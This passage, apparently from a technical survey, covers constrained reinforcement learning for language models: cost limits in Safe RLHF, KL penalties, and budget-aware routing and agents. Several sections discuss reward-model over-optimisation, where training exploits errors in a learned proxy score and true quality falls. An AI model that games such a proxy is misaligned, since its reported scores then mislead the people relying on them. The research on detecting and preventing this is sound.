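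A sweep also trains a policy for a level the user has named, whereas a C-MORL user has to choose from the stored policies, which may include none close to that level. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks the updates don't push the policies far enough in certain directions, which leaves parts of the front unexplored.

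## Language models: limits on harm and on token spending

Developers cannot directly measure how helpful or harmful a chatbot's answer is, as they can a robot's speed and power in a simulator. To make a language model both helpful and harmless, they therefore train other models to predict people's judgements, and place the constraint on those predictions. Spending limits for agents don't have this problem, because a program can count tokens, tool calls and dollars.

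### Responses as actions

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The score usually comes after the last token, so one can also treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model R learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer response y to response z with probability

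1 / (1 + exp(R(z) − R(y))).

If response y scores 1 higher than response z, the predicted probability that y is preferred is 73 per cent. PPO then fine-tunes the language model to produce responses with higher scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a requirement such as R ≥ 3 means nothing by itself, and a limit on harm needs a score with a meaningful zero.

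### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built such a score in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers ranked the same responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on helpfulness in 69 per cent of cases and on safety in 67 per cent, compared with 62 per cent when asked for a single overall preference.

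The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Each safety label is treated as a comparison between the response and an imaginary borderline response whose cost is 0. A positive cost therefore marks a response as harmful, and a cost of −3 means a predicted probability of harm of about 5 per cent.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead. In the notation of the earlier sections, J1 is the average reward score, J2 is minus the average cost score, and ε is minus the cost limit.

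They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an open chat model, in three rounds, with cost limits of 0, −3 and −3. PPO maximised the Lagrangian divided by 1 + λ, and the dual update changed the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(Ĉ − d),

where Ĉ is a moving average of the cost scores and d is the limit. As with the Minitaur, the logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ slow to recover from low values. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 1 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.041, but only from 0.1 to 0.1004.

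After the third round, crowdworkers judged 2.45 per cent of the model's responses harmful, compared with 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B. Its helpfulness also rose by 364 points in their pairwise comparisons, measured on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The three rounds don't form a sweep, though. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new prompts, including some that researchers designed to provoke harmful answers, and trained new reward and cost models. Each round started from the previous round's language model.

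### One limit against seven weights

Dai and colleagues also trained with the fixed objective R − νC, using weights ν of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' responses with those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

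This advantage must come from the course of training, from other terms in the objective, or from differences between the learned scores and GPT-4's judgements. The constrained formulation can't explain it alone, because an exact maximiser of R − νC is Pareto optimal for any positive ν, so no constrained solution could beat it on both average scores. A changing λ may well help training, as in the Safety-Gymnasium study, where adaptive multipliers sometimes beat the best fixed one.

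### What a single limit leaves unknown

A result at one limit gives one point near the frontier, and if the multiplier has settled, its value estimates the slope there. The result doesn't show how much a far stricter limit would reduce helpfulness, or whether a looser one would bring any gain. Without an unconstrained run for comparison, it may not even show whether the limit had any effect.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* includes such a run. The paper's own method, PbCRL, learns the constraint from preferences. The win rates below are against the starting model.

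| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

The reward-only model's average cost is below 0, so it would satisfy the limit from the first round of Safe RLHF. It also has a lower reward than both constrained models. If all three runs optimised the same reward, the reward-only run must not have reached the maximum reward, because a constraint can't raise the best achievable reward.

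The paper attributes the pattern to a positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness. It also describes PbCRL as shifting the whole frontier upwards, but one point per method isn't enough to show that. The two objectives may rise together while the model is still poor at both, then conflict once it nears the frontier. Runs at several stricter limits could show where the conflict begins.

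*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) comes closer to an epsilon-constraint sweep. The thesis presents MOPO, an algorithm that maximises a primary objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. It plots MOPO's front for several harmlessness thresholds alongside the fronts of other methods.

Such sweeps need not take much compute. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, under a user-specified cost limit on a single consumer graphics card. It takes its scores from the Safe RLHF project's released reward and cost models, so a sweep at this scale could at least test the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response. This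 could reduce the compute further, because each point in a sweep would no longer require fine-tuning the language model.

### The limit applies to the learned score

A cost limit of −3 can allow many harmful responses, because the limit applies to the average and very low scores on safe responses offset high scores on harmful ones. A single response that scores −3 has a predicted probability of harm of only 5 per cent. But if 70 per cent of responses score −6 and 30 per cent score +4, the average is also −3, and the cost model classifies 30 per cent of the responses as harmful.

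The cost model also makes mistakes. In the third round of Safe RLHF, it misclassified about one in seven test responses. In the comparison above, PbCRL's average cost is only 0.06 lower than Safe RLHF's, but its harmlessness win rate is 5.6 percentage points higher, which suggests that small differences in average cost reveal little about harmlessness.

Several later methods strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and adds a probabilistic one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a trained multiplier. However, if the cost model scores a kind of response incorrectly, even an absolute guarantee about those scores doesn't limit the actual harm.

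Training can make such errors more common because it searches for responses with good scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* using two reward models. One supplied the true scores and labelled the data used to train the other, an imperfect proxy. Raising the proxy's score too far can lower the true score, which is called over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this to the policy moving beyond the kinds of responses on which the proxy is reliable.

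A sweep of cost limits could therefore produce a misleading frontier, because the actual rate of harm may level off or rise even as the limit tightens and the cost score keeps falling. People, or at least a judge not used in training, should assess the responses at each limit, and the frontier plot should show the harm rate they find beside J2.

### Levels that stop over-optimisation

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraint levels to prevent over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday dialogues. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They averaged several other measures of the text's quality and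 variety as a stand-in for human ratings.

They first trained models on each of the two rewards alone. Both times the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they called the reward value at the peak the proxy point. Different rewards stop being useful at different values, and stopping the whole run early can't suit them all, so each reward gets its own level.

The two rewards also influence each other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used the data from all these runs to fit the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and set the two levels at the point where the fitted score was highest. This pair differed from the two separate proxy points and gave better results in training.

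They then compared several ways of using the levels:

- μ-PPO keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to reach its level.
- ξ-PPO does the same but requires each reward to equal its level.
- All-PPO maximises a weighted sum of the rewards while keeping each at or below its level.

μ-PPO is an epsilon-constraint problem with closeness to the starting model as J1. ξ-PPO allows its multipliers to be negative, so training pushes a reward back down when it rises too far.

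ξ-PPO had the best evaluation score at the end of training, slightly ahead of μ-PPO, whose intent reward had drifted above its level. Both beat ordinary PPO with a fixed weighted reward, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had chosen PPO's weights from ten trial runs, as many as they used to find the levels. All-PPO did worse, which they attribute to unstable training. When they trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO also stayed more stable than PPO.

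With levels 10 per cent lower, the evaluation score rose faster at first but plateaued at a lower value. With levels 10 per cent higher, training gave no weight to staying close to the starting model and pushed the rewards beyond their useful range. The purpose of sweeping the levels here is to find the single best point on the frontier, which requires an independent evaluation.

To avoid the preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the levels during one longer run. Using the Nelder-Mead algorithm, they started from three pairs of levels, trained the model to reach each pair, and replaced the pair with the worst evaluation score. This saved much computation, although one search ended at a local maximum. They caution that the range of achievable levels in their task was small, so the starting pairs might already have included a reasonable one.

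The experiment shows that the idea works with two automatic rewards and a small model. Human ratings would be slower and noisier than automatic rewards, and both ways of finding the levels depend on those ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with one learned reward model. It replaced the smooth bound on the multipliers with clipping between −1 and 1, because the smooth bound kept the multipliers high for too long after the model had met its constraint.

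### Distance from the starting model is a third objective

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model π0. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over responses y from the new model π. If every response π gives is twice as likely as it was under π0, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty keeps the text fluent and the policy where the learned scores are reliable, but it also changes the frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness.

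The returns of the three-action example can show by how much. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 0) for a full answer, (8, 5) for a careful answer and (0, 10) for a refusal. The starting model chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. For a given λ, the policy that maximises J1 + λJ2 − β × KL chooses each response with probability proportional to

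π0(y) exp((r1 + λr2)/β).

The table shows the solution at ε = 5, where J2 is exactly 5 for every β.

| β | Probability of the careful answer | J1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 7.9 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 7.1 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 5.7 | 0.13 |

At β = 3, the model meets the level mostly by mixing full answers with refusals, which the starting model already tends to produce. Helpfulness falls from 8.0 to 5.7, although neither the constraint nor the scores have changed. The trade-off between helpfulness, harmlessness and closeness to the starting model is therefore a surface, and a sweep of limits at fixed β traces one curve on it. Two frontiers are comparable only if their KL divergences are reported, or if both sweeps limit the divergence to the same value.

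Keeping β fixed in the code may not keep the KL penalty's weight fixed relative to reward. Dai and colleagues split the penalty equally between reward and cost, so its weight stays at β/2 after the division by 1 + λ. The reward's weight falls to 1/(1 + λ), so the penalty's weight relative to reward is (1 + λ)β/2. At their β of 0.1, that is 0.1 when λ = 1 and 0.25 when λ = 4. In a sweep with this objective, stricter limits would usually need a higher λ and so penalise movement from the reference model more heavily relative to reward. Some of the reward that seems lost to safety would then be due to the KL penalty.

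The penalty also limits movement only within a single round. Safe RLHF sets a new starting model after each round, so the movement can add up across rounds, much as the allowed losses do in C-MORL.

Removing the penalty would give the highest frontier as measured by the learned scores, but some of those scores might be wrong. Coste and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that combining several reward models with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance. A smaller penalty can be enough when the scores are more reliable.

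The penalty also makes the best policy unique for each λ, because it removes ties as the entropy bonus does in the monitoring problem. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies RLHF with such a penalty and a minimum level for each secondary objective, and proves convergence for the last policy in training.

### Routing between a cheap and an expensive model

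The second trade-off is between task success and cost. In *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a router. At each step of a task, it chooses whether GPT-4.1 or the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini acts next.

The BoPO researchers traced a frontier of success against average cost using weights instead of limits. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, BoPO solved more than 63 per cent of tasks at $0.125 per task, excluding the cost of the router. GPT-4.1 alone solved 63.5 per cent at a higher cost, and the mini model alone solved 40 per cent.

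The same weight penalizes a dollar of spending differently from task to task, because the training reward rescales each task's cost to run from 0 for the cheaper of the two single-model strategies to 1 for the more expensive one. A dollar counts for more on tasks where the two strategies cost nearly the same. The plot shows cost in unscaled dollars, so even perfect training would not necessarily produce the best frontier there.

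They then imposed a hard cap on the number of GPT-4.1 calls per task, without retraining. The router receives the number of remaining calls, and once it has used them all, the mini model takes over. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks solved.

| Router | At most 5 calls | At most 10 calls | At most 15 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoPO, small weight on cost | 48.0 | 54.5 | 60.0 |
| BoPO, large weight on cost | 54.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 |
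| GPT-4.1 until the cap | 49.5 | 51.0 | 54.5 |

The router trained with a small weight does best at the loosest cap but uses its calls too freely at the tightest. The router trained with a large weight uses too few calls, only about 8 when allowed 15. Choosing the better router at each cap gives 54.2, 56.6 and 60.0 per cent, but this requires training both and testing them at every cap. Zhang, Xia and colleagues conclude that future routers should learn during training to adapt to the remaining budget.

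### One agent for many budgets

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents in this way to control their own spending rather than to choose between models. They used the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3.5. In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, with a budget for steps, tokens or tool calls. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid with a budget for turns. Each policy handles many levels of one kind of budget, like the Minitaur's level-conditioned policy, and receives the total and remaining budget as text at every turn.

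Programs check whether the agent has solved the task and count the tokens it has used, so there is no learned score to exploit. Training used no KL penalty, which leaves only two objectives.

For AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues first trained an agent on task success alone and measured how many steps it used per episode. They set the six training budgets at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of that count, which for the larger model were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps. The tightest budget would bind in nearly every episode and the loosest in about one in ten, which avoids the wasted limits seen in Craftax.

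For each budget b, the agent must maximise its success rate while exceeding b in at most 5 per cent of episodes. J2 is therefore the negative of the probability of exceeding b, and ε is fixed at −0.05, so the sweep varies b instead of ε. Separate constraints matter because a constraint on the average across all six budgets would let the agent overspend in 30 per cent of episodes at the tightest budget if it never overspent at the others.

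Each budget has its own multiplier. One of their rewards, called Dual, combines this learned price with a penalty that grows with the overspend:

success − price − ½ × min(spending/b − 1, 1).

Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and both penalties apply only when the number of steps exceeds the budget. For example, if an agent solves a task in 25 steps with a budget of 20, and the penalties are 0.3 and 0.125, it earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.125 = 0.575.

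The second penalty is necessary because training compares eight attempts at the same task and budget, and subtracts their average return from each attempt's return. If all eight overspend, the first penalty is the same for each and cancels out. If all eight also fail at the task, the agent can't learn anything from the first penalty alone, but it can still learn from the second, which is lower for smaller overruns.

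For the larger model, the penalty for overspending changes by 0.06 × (overspend rate − 0.05) per update, between 0 and a cap of 0.5. If the agent always overspends, the penalty reaches the cap in nine updates. If it then never overspends, the penalty takes 167 updates to return to zero, more than the 120 in the whole run. Early overspending can therefore leave the penalty too high, as in the Minitaur section's method for strict budgets. The cap ensures that an overspent success never earns less reward than a failure within budget. But because the penalty is capped, the agent may keep exceeding the 5 per cent limit, so Lamb and colleagues still recommend a hard cutoff where the budget is strict.

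They compared ten budget-dependent rewards by the share of tasks solved within budget. The table shows results for seven of them, averaged over eight combinations of model, environment and budget type. The gap is the average number of percentage points by which a reward trails the best one at each budget.

| Reward | What happens after overspending | Gap | Best at what share of budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
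| Dual | Learned price and growing penalty | 2.9 | 10.8% |
| Gate | Success earns nothing | 3.3 | 12.4% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Smoothly growing penalty | 3.8 | 20.1% |
| Gate-Neg | Return is always −1 | 6.0 | 16.1% |
| Rate | Learned price only | 7.5 | 3.1% |
| Trunc | Episode stops at the budget | 7.6 | 6.6% |
| Linear-Mag | Linearly growing penalty only | 14.0 | 3.1% |

Lamb and colleagues find Gate surprisingly competitive, but its return is exactly the quantity they measure, so no other reward could beat it if training were perfect. Dual's lead of 0.4 points over Gate must therefore come from easier training or from chance. Most comparisons use one random seed, and three seeds of Linear-Mag differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets, so this lead is weak evidence that Dual is better. Trunc optimises the same quantity as Gate by ending episodes at the budget, but the agent then never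 experiences what happens beyond it.

Without this training, stating the budget in the prompt helped little. Given 36 steps, more than any budget used in training, the untrained model with 9 billion parameters solved only 37 per cent of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the one with 4 billion solved only 19 per cent. The better budget-dependent rewards raised both success within budget and the share of episodes that stayed within it. Their results often converged at loose budgets, where the constraint matters less.

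Gate-Neg generally kept the most episodes within budget, but with somewhat less success, and no reward prevented overruns at every budget. In BabyAI, overruns were generally largest as a share of the budget at the tightest budget.

The larger model trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also made more tool calls per step when it had fewer steps, averaging about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. An agent trained only on success made about one call per step at any budget. When the budget limited tool calls instead of steps, the number of calls depended mainly on task difficulty and changed little with the stated budget.

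The behaviour carried over to AppWorld budgets that the agents had not seen in training. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, the larger model's success within budget kept rising beyond 29 steps, its largest training budget. On ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, success rose with the step budget and then levelled off.
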